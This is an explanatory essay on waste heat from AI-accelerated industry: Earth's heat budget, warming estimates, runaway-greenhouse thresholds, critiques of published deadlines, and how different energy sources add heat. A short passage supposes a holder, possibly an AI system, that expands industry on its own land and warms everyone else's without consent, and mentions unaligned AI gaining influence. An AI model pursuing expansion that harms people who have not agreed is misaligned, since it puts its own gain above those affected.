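# Waste heat and planetary environmental limits under AI-scale industrial expansion

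## The Earth's heat budget and the question of who shares it

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. Past a certain scale, industry on Earth would therefore make the surface too hot for people, even if fuel and ore were still plentiful. Human energy use is still far below that scale. The limit matters mainly if artificial intelligence (AI) lets industry grow hundreds or thousands of times over. It would then raise a problem of property as well as physics, because everyone shares the Earth's limited capacity to radiate heat.

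Suppose that one holder (a company, a state or an AI system) owns a tenth of the world's land and covers it with factories and computers. Its machines run at 1,200 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), about sixty times what the whole world uses now. That averages about 80 watts per square metre (W/m²) over the holder's land and about 2.4 W/m² over the whole surface of the Earth. The global figure is close to the present effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Although the holder builds only on its own land, the other nine tenths warms too, and the owners of that land have neither built anything nor agreed to the warming.

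Whether the other nine tenths of the land warms as much as the holder's tenth depends on how the holder gets its power. If it burns coal or gas, the carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and its concentration rises as much over the nine tenths as over the tenth. Waste heat spreads less evenly. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) puts the heat that people release at a few W/m² in suburbs and several hundred in dense city centres, and the warming is strongest close to the source, especially at night and in winter. The holder's own land would therefore probably be the hottest place to live.

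Most of the heat a city produces soon leaves it. In 1878 a writer named Eaton calculated from London's coal consumption that the city gave off about 12 W/m², enough to warm the air between its buildings by about 1.2 °C an hour. At that rate, London would have become about 30 °C hotter than the countryside in a day, which did not happen. Luke Howard, who first described the extra warmth of cities, had already wondered in 1833 why so many fires had so little effect on the thermometer. Li and colleagues explain that other processes remove the heat about as fast as the city produces it. The wind carries much of it to other places.

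### Why energy use ends as heat

A machine converts the energy it uses from a concentrated form, such as fuel or electric current, into a dispersed one without destroying any of it, and the energy ends up as heat at roughly the temperature of the surroundings. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969, "All the energy used by man is transformed into heat."

Efficiency figures can hide the fact that useful energy also becomes heat. In the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the think tank Ember estimates that two thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, most familiarly from engines and the cooling towers of power stations. The useful third soon becomes heat too. The energy that moves a car ends up warming its tyres, its brakes and the air it stirs, and the light from a lamp warms the walls. Computer chips are the clearest example,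 because they lift nothing and store almost nothing, so practically all the energy that enters them leaves as heat. A more efficient chip does more calculation per joule, but it still turns practically all of that energy into heat.

A small share of the energy people use does not become waste heat on Earth. Smelted aluminium stores some of the energy used to make it, and a little light and radio escapes to space. Balbi and Lingam (2025) therefore note in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that waste heat is somewhat less than total energy use, but they treat the two as equal in their calculations. That seems reasonable for planetary-scale estimates.

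### How the Earth loses heat

Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, describe the Earth's surface as closed to matter but open to energy. Sunlight arrives at around 10<sup>17</sup> watts, and infrared radiation, which all warm objects emit, leaves at nearly the same rate. Heat leaves the planet almost entirely as radiation, because very little matter escapes to carry it away and empty space does not conduct it. Air conditioners and cooling towers only move heat from one part of the Earth to another. Discharging warm water into the sea can delay the warming of the air, but the heat remains on the planet until it radiates away.

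The Earth's heat budget is the balance between the energy that reaches the planet and the energy that leaves it. NASA's *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget* gives the main figures. A square metre at the top of the atmosphere that directly faces the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. Half the globe is always dark and most of the rest receives sunlight at an angle, so the average over the whole planet is a quarter of that, 340 W/m². (Climate scientists quote most such figures as averages over land and sea, day and night.) Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of this energy back to space. The Earth absorbs the remaining 240 W/m² or so, about two thirds of it at the surface.

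That energy returns to space in several steps. Evaporating water carries more than half of the surface's share into the air and releases it when the vapour condenses into cloud and rain. Rising warm air carries a little more, and infrared radiation carries the rest. Only a small part of that radiation reaches space directly, because water vapour, carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb most of it and radiate in all directions, including back down. Five or six kilometres up, the gas overhead is thin enough for heat to escape freely. The absorption and re-emission keep the surface at about 15 °C on average, more than 30 °C warmer than it would be without an atmosphere.

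The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so a 1% rise in temperature increases the radiation by about 4%. A warming planet therefore sheds heat faster, which normally brings its heat budget back into balance and stops the warming.

Heat from machines warms the ground, the air and the water, and the warmer planet radiates more. Warming continues until the outgoing radiation equals the absorbed sunlight plus the added heat, meaning the part of the waste heat that would not have reached the surface without industry. The temperature then stays at this higher level for as long as the machines run. Balbi and Lingam write this balance as an equation and solve it for temperature. Every added watt warms the planet a little, however small the total, so any limit on added heat depends on how much warming somebody is prepared to accept.

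### Albedo, forcing and imbalance

Industry can also change the budget without releasing any heat, for example by changing the Earth's albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects. The albedo would be about 0.84 if ice covered the whole Earth and about 0.14 if forest did, according to NASA; the actual figure is about 0.30. If it fell by just 0.01, the planet would absorb an extra 3.4 W/m², about eighty times the heat from all present human energy use. An owner who paved a continent with dark material would therefore change everyone's heat budget, even before running any machines there.

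Climate scientists measure such changes as radiative forcing, which is how much an influence alters the heat budget, in W/m², usually compared with 1750. Extra carbon dioxide is a positive forcing because it obstructs outgoing heat, while bright haze from burning sulphurous fuel is a negative one because it reflects sunlight. Waste heat can be measured in the same unit and so compared with greenhouse gases, though only roughly, since the warming also depends somewhat on where the energy enters the system.

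*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures. Long-lived greenhouse gases now exert a forcing of 3.58 W/m², including 2.37 from carbon dioxide. Haze and its effects on clouds offset about 0.96. Including ozone and some smaller items, the total human forcing in 2025 was 3.10 W/m². The likely range is 2.35 to 3.83, mostly because the effect of haze is uncertain. Balbi and Lingam, among others, use an older figure of 2.7 W/m² for the forcing from greenhouse gases, but it matches the 2019 total for all human influences, after subtracting the cooling from haze.

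The Earth's energy imbalance is the energy it absorbs minus the energy it radiates at a given time. It measures the part of the climate forcing that warming has not yet offset. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.12 W/m² for 2013–2025, against 0.40 for 1976–1995. The imbalance is smaller than the forcing because people have already warmed the Earth by about 1.4 °C, and the warmer Earth loses roughly 2 W/m² more than it otherwise would. The remaining 1 W/m² or so continues to accumulate as heat, about 90% of it in the ocean. Because water warms slowly, the surface would keep warming for some time even if the forcing stopped rising, and the same lag would apply to waste heat.

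### The present scale

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 TW, according to the Energy Institute. That was 1.7% more than the year before and about six times the level of 75 years ago. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a higher International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 TW. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, either total comes to about 0.04 W/m². Fossil fuels provide 86% of the supply by the Energy Institute's count, so most of this is added heat.

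| Item in the heat budget | W/m² over the whole Earth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed | about 240 | NASA |
| Forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases, 2025 | 3.58 | Forster and colleagues |
| Forcing from all human influences, 2025 | 3.10 | Forster and colleagues |
| Energy imbalance, 2013–2025 | 1.12 | Forster and colleagues |
| Heat from radioactivity inside the Earth | about 0.07 | Balbi and Lingam |
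| Heat from human energy use | about 0.04 | Balbi and Lingam |

Human industry runs at only one part in 6,000 of the power the Earth gets from the Sun, but it already looks large beside other natural flows. By the estimates of Halloy and colleagues, the world's machines run at about the same order of power as the heat flowing out of the planet's interior. They also run at about a tenth of the power that all the world's plants capture in growing.

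Greenhouse gases affect today's climate far more than waste heat does. Loeb (2026), in *Earth's Energy Imbalance*, calculated that the surplus energy the Earth has taken up since 2000 is 26 times all the primary energy people used in that time. The fall in sulphur pollution, including the switch to cleaner shipping fuel, also added about 0.1 W/m² of heating between 2020 and 2025, according to IGCC's policymaker briefing *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026). That is more than twice the heat from all the world's engines, furnaces and data centres.

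### Three separate questions

The case of the holder with a tenth of the land mixes together three things that are worth pulling apart.

How much industry the planet can support is mostly a question of physics. It depends on where the energy comes from and what else the industry emits, but also on how much warming people will accept, which physics cannot determine.

Whether industry's environmental burden can be kept inside its maker's borders depends little on the amount of industry. A planet with room for a hundred times today's energy use would still have one atmosphere, and the neighbours of even a small factory breathe some of what it emits. Land has boundaries that an owner can defend, but it is much less clear that a share of the heat budget does. If it does not, owning a fair share of the world's resources protects people less than it seems to. That would be a problem for the strategy-stealing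 assumption, the claim that people with equal resources can do whatever an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with theirs) can do to gain influence.

Knowing the exact limit would not change the holder's reasons for staying under it or exceeding it. The holder keeps everything its factories make, while most of the land that warms belongs to others. If damage were proportional to land area, the holder would suffer a tenth of it and could gain from expansion that left the world as a whole worse off. It might stop sooner if it cares about its neighbours or fears them, or not at all if its machines work well at temperatures that would kill a person.

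Waste heat of 0.04 W/m² is not an urgent problem, but some people think it needs attention now because of AI. Economies grow slowly partly because they need workers, who take about twenty years to raise. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2024) published as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that computers have not removed this constraint because they can do only a small portion of the tasks in an economy. If AI and robots could do all of them, including building more chips, robots and power plants, the number of people would no longer limit growth. Present energy statistics show no sign of such a change. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, but the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* attributes only a slim share of the growth in world electricity demand to them. Shulman's argument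 concerns what machines might build, however, and would hold even if the chips themselves used very little power. In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris name waste heat as the physical limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around. They place the danger at the point where machines give off more heat than the Earth radiates to space. That threshold is far too high, because 240 W/m² of added heat would double the planet's intake, and people would be in trouble long before then.

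## How much warming waste heat would cause

Balbi and Lingam use a simple model to make a first estimate of how much added heat would warm the Earth. They treat the planet as one surface with a single temperature, under an atmosphere that absorbs part of the infrared radiation rising from it. Their formula works reasonably well for small amounts of heat, but it predicts far too little warming for an economy a thousand times larger than today's.

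### The temperature formula

The surface in this model gains energy from the Sun, the atmosphere and machines. Sunlight supplies S(1 − A)/4, where S is the 1,360 W/m² of direct sunlight and A is the albedo, about 0.3. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of the surface's infrared radiation and sends half of that back down. Machines add a flow Q. The surface loses σT<sup>4</sup>, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a physical constant. When the temperature has settled, the gains equal the loss:

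S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT<sup>4</sup> + Q = σT<sup>4</sup>

Moving the atmosphere's contribution to the right-hand side gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT<sup>4</sup>, with τ = 1 − ε/2.

Here τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that effectively escapes to space. It is about 0.61 for the present Earth, because a surface at 288 K (15 °C) radiates 390 W/m² and about 240 W/m² leaves the planet.

Without industry Q is zero, and the same equation gives the starting temperature T<sub>0</sub>. Dividing one equation by the other cancels both τ and σ:

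(T/T<sub>0</sub>)<sup>4</sup> = 1 + Q ÷ [S(1 − A)/4]

The term in square brackets is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 238 W/m² with these values. The warming is therefore

ΔT = T<sub>0</sub> × [(1 + Q/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

As long as Q is small, this comes to about 0.3 °C for each W/m² of added heat.

Balbi and Lingam's result is independent of the atmosphere only because they assume that the atmosphere stays the same, and it would not. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so τ would fall. Melting snow and ice would uncover darker ground and water, so A would fall too. Clouds would change in height and extent. These responses, called feedbacks, increase the warming on balance, so Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula probably underestimates it. The formula also gives only the final temperature and omits the delay caused by the oceans.

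### Ten to ten thousand times today's energy use

The table applies the formula to multiples of today's energy use. It assumes that all the energy becomes added heat, as it would if it came from fusion or fossil fuel. (Solar power heats the planet less.)

| Energy use | Power (TW) | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with standard climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
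| 10 times | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 4 | 1.2 °C | 3 °C |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 40 | 11 °C | no reliable figure |
| 10,000 times | 200,000 | 400 | 80 °C | no reliable figure |

The last column includes the feedbacks. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 3 °C in its 2021 assessment, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. A doubling produces a forcing of about 3.9 W/m², so each W/m² causes a little under 0.8 °C of warming, two and a half times what the formula gives. This fits fairly well with the warming so far, which is 1.4 °C for about 2 W/m² of extra heat loss.

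If energy use grew a hundredfold, its heat would warm the Earth about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, in addition to the warming already caused by greenhouse gases. Someone who filled a tenth of the world's land with machines, releasing 2.4 W/m² averaged over the Earth's surface, would add about 1.8 °C of warming for everyone. The same calculation in reverse gives a heat allowance, the amount of heat that can be added without exceeding a chosen limit on warming. A limit of 1 °C of extra warming would allow about 1.3 W/m², or about 33 times today's energy use.

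Neither method is reliable for the bottom two rows. Climate sensitivity describes how the Earth responds near its present temperature. Extending it to 30 °C for a thousandfold increase and 300 °C for ten thousandfold assumes a linear response that may not hold. The formula instead keeps τ at 0.61 even on a planet 80 °C hotter, where the air would be nearly half steam, which lets very little infrared radiation through. Somewhere between the second and fourth multiples in the table, the Earth could become unable to settle at any temperature that leaves it with oceans.

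### The runaway greenhouse

A hotter surface usually sends more heat to space. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain why this increase has a limit on a planet with oceans. Warm air above the sea fills with water vapour, which absorbs infrared radiation at almost every wavelength, so heat can reach space only from high up, where little vapour lies overhead. Once vapour makes up most of the atmosphere, condensation fixes the temperature of that high layer. Further surface warming evaporates more water and thickens the lower atmosphere, but the high layer radiates no more heat to space than before.

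A planet that takes in more energy than this maximum enters a runaway greenhouse. It keeps warming until all its water has evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 K (over 1,100 °C). At that temperature the surface emits radiation at shorter wavelengths, which water vapour lets through. Venus probably went through a runaway greenhouse, and Goldblatt and Watson expect the brightening Sun to cause one on Earth in around two billion years.

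They also think people are unlikely to be able to start a runaway greenhouse with carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide traps heat but doesn't supply any, and the Earth absorbs 240 W/m² of sunlight, which is less than the maximum it can radiate. Waste heat, by contrast, adds to the total that the Earth has to radiate. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) uses the same accounting for planets heated internally by tides, where a watt released inside the planet counts as much towards the limit as a watt of absorbed sunlight.

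That paper puts the maximum for a planet of the Earth's mass at 280 to 310 W/m². A thousand times today's energy use would bring the Earth's total to 240 + 40 = 280 W/m², the bottom of that range. The margin is probably smaller, because a warming Earth also absorbs more sunlight as its ice melts and its air holds more water vapour.

Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model until the model could no longer reach a stable temperature. That happened at 375 W/m² of average sunlight, compared with 341 today. The threshold was higher than simpler models had suggested because dry air sinks over the subtropics and lets more heat escape to space. Cloud feedback lowered the threshold, which rose above 400 W/m² when the feedback was switched off.

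The extra sunlight in the model was 34 W/m², and the Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, so about 24 W/m² of added heat should have the same effect. That is roughly 600 times today's energy use. By this model, a thousandfold increase would be well past the threshold, and the Earth would keep warming beyond the 11 °C in the table until it lost its oceans.

Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, also found that a runaway started at 375 W/m² when the air contained 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but they used a later version of the same model and were not trying to find the exact threshold. The air now contains more carbon dioxide than that, which should lower the threshold slightly. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) lists thresholds from several models, measured as sunlight on a surface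 facing the Sun. They range from about 1,340 W/m², for an atmosphere of pure vapour, to about 1,500 for the three-dimensional model. The Earth receives 1,360 now, so the lowest value does not describe its present, much drier air. For Earth-like air saturated with vapour, the figure is about 1,430, give or take 10%. That would put the threshold at only 300 times today's energy use, with an error margin that includes zero.

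Chaverot and colleagues note that in some models the climate at this stage settles into a hot, wet state, which can average nearly 77 °C, instead of running away. Whether it runs away matters a great deal for the oceans but very little for people, because in the simulations of Leconte and colleagues the hottest land already reaches about 100 °C before the runaway begins.

### What boiling the oceans would take

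People who worry about AI sometimes say it might "boil the oceans". For that to happen literally, waste heat would have to pass the runaway threshold, somewhere around 12,000 TW or more, and stay above it for a very long time.

The oceans would not boil at 100 °C, because water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere above it, and evaporation would raise that atmospheric pressure. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that with the surface at 100 °C, vapour would double the weight of the atmosphere, which would raise the boiling point. Some liquid would remain until 374 °C (647 K), the temperature above which liquid water cannot exist. By then, the vapour pressure at the surface would be hundreds of times today's air pressure.

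The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kg of water. Evaporating a kilogram of cold seawater takes about 2.5 million joules, so evaporating all of it would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules, or more than five million years of the world's present energy use. If industry used a thousand times as much energy, it would still take over 5,000 years, even if none of the added heat escaped to space.

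Much of the heat would escape to space. In the main simulation by Chaverot and colleagues, the planet absorbed only 12 to 25 W/m² more than it lost during the runaway, partly because thick clouds reflected more sunlight. At that rate, the ocean would take roughly 8,000 to 18,000 years to evaporate. The simulation took more than a century to evaporate 1.5 bar of water, out of 273 bar in the whole ocean, which also suggests about 18,000 years. At 10,000 times today's energy use, evaporating the ocean would still take around 600 years.

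Switching the machines off might stop the process if it is still at an early stage. Chaverot and colleagues reduced the sunlight on a simulated planet that had reached 96 °C. A cut from 400 to 375 W/m² was too small, but at 350 W/m² the vapour condensed and the planet returned to a mild climate. The simulated planet had no continents or carbon dioxide and had lost only a small part of its ocean, so the result is weak evidence about whether the process could be reversed later.

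These long timescales do not protect people, because people live at the surface, which warms first. If all the heat from a thousandfold increase went into the top hundred metres of the sea, that layer would at first warm by about 4 °C a year. Mixing with deeper water and heat loss to space would slow the warming, but the land and upper ocean could still become deadly within decades, before much of the water had evaporated.

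### Estimates from Budyko to Freitas

Budyko predicted in 1969, as quoted by Balbi and Lingam, that at the growth rate of the time, the heat humans produce would be comparable to the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Growth has since slowed. If energy use kept growing at 2.1% a year, its average between 1964 and 2024, waste heat would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 400 years from now.

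Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist, projected in 2008 that if energy use kept growing much as it had, its waste heat would warm the Earth by about 10 °C within 350 years. This agrees with the table's row for a thousandfold increase, since growth of 2% a year for 350 years multiplies energy use about a thousand times. Both estimates have the same weakness, which is that the warming might not stop at 10 °C.

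Mark Flanner of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research looked at a much nearer date and used a full climate model. In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues took each country's use of fossil and nuclear energy, spread it within the country by population density, added rough daily and yearly cycles, and released the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. They put the global average heat release at 0.028 W/m² in 2005, rising to 0.06 in 2040 and 0.19 in 2100, which implies growth of about 2% a year in the later period.

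Waste heat at the 2005 level and the level projected for 2040 did not significantly change continent-wide temperatures, but the level projected for 2100 warmed continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. People release most of the heat in a few regions, so the effect was much larger than the global average of 0.19 W/m² would suggest. In western Europe, the average was already 0.68 W/m² in 2005. UCAR's summary *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* puts the regional heat at up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide.

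Spread over the whole Earth, Flanner's 0.19 W/m² of waste heat would cause about 0.15 °C of warming, even with the usual feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam cite this work among studies in which waste heat raises the global temperature by up to about 1 °C over the next century, which Flanner's figures do not support.

They also test their formula against the simulations. For the United States and western Europe, with 1.2 W/m² of heat in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a weaker test than it looks. The formula describes a whole planet, which can lose heat only to space, whereas wind also carries heat out of a region. Omitting wind makes the formula's answer too high, but omitting feedbacks makes it too low, so the two errors may partly cancel.

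Balbi and Lingam conclude that a technological civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable in roughly a thousand years or less. They start with the energy use of about 1800, let it grow by 1, 2 or 3% a year, and mark two danger points. The first is a rise of 6 °C, which a 2018 study by Strona and Bradshaw found might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity. The second is a rise of 42 °C, at which a planet begins to lose its water to space in some models, though simulations by Leconte and colleagues cast doubt on that kind of loss because the upper air stayed too cold and dry. Counting from today's higher energy use, Balbi and Lingam's formula reaches 6 °C after about 630 years of 1% growth, or 315 years at 2%.

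By the same formula, a rise of 42 °C takes about 170 W/m², or 4,300 times today's energy use. Leconte and colleagues calculated that the oceans would start to evaporate without limit at about a seventh of that. Even a sevenfold error in the threshold changes the date of reaching it surprisingly little, because energy use grows sevenfold in about 200 years at 1% a year and in 13 years at 15%. The date depends far more on the growth rate, which cannot be derived from physics.

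In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Robert Freitas, a researcher on molecular-scale machines, set the limit for heat from all human activity at about 10<sup>15</sup> watts, or 1,000 TW. Climatologists had speculated that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas expected tiny robots to use about 10 kilowatts per kilogram, so the world could run 100 million tonnes of them within that limit. Divided among ten billion people, that would be 10 kg of robots each, using 100 kilowatts, about forty times the average power use per person today.

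Freitas called his limit of a thousand terawatts a fairly liberal estimate, and he had little to base it on, but it is still a good rough figure. That much waste heat is about 2 W/m², which would cause 1.5 °C of warming at standard climate sensitivity. Only running machines count toward the limit, and a more efficient design would allow more of them to run.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, applied similar reasoning to robots that copy themselves by eating living things, often called "grey goo". If heat did not matter and the robots started out spread over the globe, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Limiting the warming they added to about 4 °C would lengthen this to some 20 months. Freitas found this reassuring because faster machines would run hotter and people would notice them sooner. But the heat would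 only make the machines easier to detect. They could still go faster if they could withstand the temperature and nobody stopped them.

### The "Kelvin Limit"

A July 2026 blog post, *The Kelvin Limit*, drew attention to a much shorter deadline of 67 years. The figure comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan business school and Steven Smith of the space company Blue Origin. They define the Kelvin Limit as the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 K, or 100 °C.

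Their method is close to Balbi and Lingam's. They calculate how much added heat a planet at 373 K would have to radiate, divide it by the world's present energy use of 633 exajoules a year, and take the natural logarithm, which gives 10. Dividing 10 by the yearly growth rate of energy use gives the number of years until the planet reaches 373 K: 1,000 years at 1%, 333 at 3% and 67 at 15%.

Nachtrieb and Smith's 67-year calculation goes wrong by applying a 15% growth rate to all human energy use. That is the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI and data centres, which they say used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The blog post misreads the starting figure as the demand of data centres alone. Data centres use less than 0.3% of the world's energy, so starting from their share would add about 40 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a separate simulation in which AI grows at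 15% and everything else at 2%, but the 67-year figure does not come from it.

The calculation also has a smaller error in its starting temperature. A result of 10 fits a planet that starts at 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth would have without any greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K gives 9.3 and shortens the time to 62 years.

As the blog post points out, the Earth would be uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C. If all energy use grew at 15% a year, it would increase a hundredfold and cause about 3 °C of warming in 31 years, and it would reach the runaway threshold of Leconte and colleagues in about 43. The Kelvin Limit is therefore a poor deadline, because it assumes too much growth and sets the temperature too high, errors that push the date in opposite directions. The recent growth of data centres cannot show whether the whole economy could grow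 this fast, because that depends on what machines can build without people.

### A tenth planetary boundary?

William Zhu and Lei Zhu set an even shorter deadline in a series of papers published in 2026. The first, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, proposes that there is a limit to the heat civilisation can release before ecosystems collapse, but gives no number for it. It also describes the Earth as already radiating heat at close to its maximum rate. This is wrong, because the Earth could radiate at least 40 W/m² more than it does now, though only by becoming much hotter.

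Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They propose adding AI and its heat as a tenth boundary to the planetary boundaries framework, which estimates safe limits for nine Earth-system processes.

They take the world to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and multiply that 0.3 °C by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, which gives 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. They then divide by the Earth's energy imbalance, which they put at 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules a year, and get 6.5 years until warming reaches 1.5 °C.

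The arithmetic is correct, but Zhu and Zhu wrongly call the imbalance "un-emitted waste heat". Greenhouse gases cause most of it. Their equation sets the whole imbalance equal to the heat from existing human activity, plus the heat from AI, minus whatever AI saves, with no separate term for greenhouse gases. Yet they acknowledge in the surrounding text that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that heat from AI is a minor factor at present.

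In their own later paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) put all direct human heat at 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year, one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. They add that eliminating this direct heat would leave the build-up of heat virtually unchanged. Using their figure instead of the imbalance corrects the 6.5 years to about 240, even if none of the heat escaped to space. For data centres alone, at their present size, the time would be around 80,000 years.

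Part II also includes a scenario in which uncontrolled AI growth shortens the deadline to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW, starting immediately. That is ten to twenty times the world's current energy use.

Warming has already reached about 1.4 °C, and the world may well pass 1.5 °C sooner than Zhu and Zhu calculate because of greenhouse gases. Risks keep rising at 1.5 °C, but it is a political target, not a known point of collapse. Waste heat may not need a tenth planetary boundary, because the framework's existing limit for climate change already includes a maximum radiative forcing in W/m². Added heat could count towards that limit, and would currently make up about 1% of the total forcing.

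## Which energy sources add heat to the planet

How much of a machine's waste heat is new to the planet depends on its energy source. Identical data centres give off the same amount of heat whether they run on coal or wind. Burning coal adds heat because the coal's energy would otherwise have stayed underground for millions of years. Wind power only changes where heat is released, since friction with trees, hills and waves would have turned the wind's energy into the same amount of heat within a few days.

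### Fuel, natural flows and power from orbit

Fossil fuels, uranium and the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would use all hold stored energy, and releasing it adds the same amount of heat to the planet. Each watt of electricity from these sources adds more than a watt of heat, because power stations turn only part of their heat into electricity. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, assume that this share is 35 to 50%, so each watt of electricity adds two to three watts of heat. They also count geothermal power as a source of added heat.

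Wind, waves, rivers and tides already carry energy through the climate, and that energy becomes heat whether or not a turbine captures it first. Using it adds almost no heat, apart from the heat of making and maintaining the equipment.

Cowern and Ahn also discuss ocean thermal plants, which would cool the surface. The plants run on the temperature difference between warm surface water and the cold deep sea. Because they are very inefficient, they move a lot of heat downwards. At 6% efficiency, they send nearly 16 watts of heat into the deep ocean for each watt of electricity. Cowern and Ahn ignore the slow return of this heat to the surface, but the heat has not left the planet. A cooler surface radiates less to space, so the Earth as a whole would gain heat while the plants ran.

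Power from orbit is closer to fuel than to ordinary solar power. A satellite can collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beam the energy down as microwaves, all of which is new to the planet. If the receiver on the ground converts 80% of the beam, each watt of electricity adds 1.25 watts of heat. Orbiting mirrors that shone extra sunlight onto ordinary panels would be far worse. The panels would absorb nearly all of the extra light and convert about a fifth, which makes almost five watts of added heat per watt of electricity. (Computers in orbit would avoid the problem by using the power there.)

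### What a solar panel adds

The ground absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it, so most of the heat from a solar panel would have appeared anyway. The added heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected and the darker panel absorbs. Balbi and Lingam write it as

Q<sub>s</sub> = (S/4) × f × (A − A<sub>s</sub>)

where S/4 and A are again the average sunlight and the planet's albedo, f is the fraction of the planet under panels and A<sub>s</sub> is the albedo of the panels. The panels absorb P = (S/4) × f × (1 − A<sub>s</sub>), and dividing one by the other gives

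Q<sub>s</sub>/P = (A − A<sub>s</sub>)/(1 − A<sub>s</sub>)

For perfectly black panels and an albedo of 0.3, that is 0.3 watts of added heat per watt. This makes solar power look better than it is, because P is all the light the panels absorb, and real panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity. If η is the share of the incoming sunlight that a panel converts, the electricity is (S/4) × f × η, and therefore

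added heat per watt of electricity = (A − A<sub>s</sub>)/η

The heat that solar panels add depends heavily on the surface beneath them. *Evaluation of MODIS-derived estimates of the albedo over the Atacama Desert* reports satellite-measured albedos averaging above 0.35 for the Sahara and Arabia, and between 0.15 and 0.35 for other deserts. The open sea reflects about 6% of sunlight. For panels that convert 20% of sunlight to electricity and reflect 5%, the formula gives 1.5 watts of added heat per watt of electricity in the Sahara and 0.05 at sea.

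The planetary albedo of 0.3 that Balbi and Lingam use comes mostly from clouds, and panels cannot absorb light that doesn't reach them. The calculation should therefore use the albedo of the ground and the sunlight that reaches it. Some of the light that the ground reflects doesn't escape to space, because clouds send it back down or the air absorbs it. For this reason, Levinson, Vahmani and colleagues, who study reflective roofs and pavements, treat the albedo of the surface separately from the sunlight that leaves the top of the atmosphere. A reasonable guess is that three quarters of the reflected light escapes. This roughly fits the finding in *Radiative forcing reduced by early twenty-first century increase in land albedo* that a 2.2% rise in the albedo of snow-free land produced a forcing of −0.164 W/m², if such land reflects about a fifth of its sunlight.

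| Surface under the panels | Its albedo | Added heat per watt of electricity | Corrected for air and clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.06 | 0.05 W | 0.04 W |
| Grass or crops | 0.20 | 0.75 W | 0.6 W |
| Darker desert | 0.25 | 1.0 W | 0.75 W |
| Sahara or Arabia | 0.35 | 1.5 W | 1.1 W |

Solar panels on the brightest deserts add about as much heat as they supply in electricity. That is about half as much heat as a nuclear plant adds for the same electricity, and panels twice as efficient would halve it.

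### Measurements at real solar farms

*A global assessment of the effects of solar farms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to compare 116 large solar farms with the land around them, before and after construction. Albedo fell by 0.016 on average, by 0.025 on barren land and by 0.088 in Arabia. These drops are much smaller than the table implies, partly because there are gaps between the rows of panels. But the gaps also reduce the electricity from each square metre of land, so the heat added per watt of electricity need not change much. If the Arabian site receives 250 W/m² of sunlight and supplies 15 W/m² of electricity, it adds about 1.1 watts of heat per watt of electricity, as in the table. An average farm with 200 W/m² of sunlight and 8 W/m² of output would add about 0.3 watts per watt.

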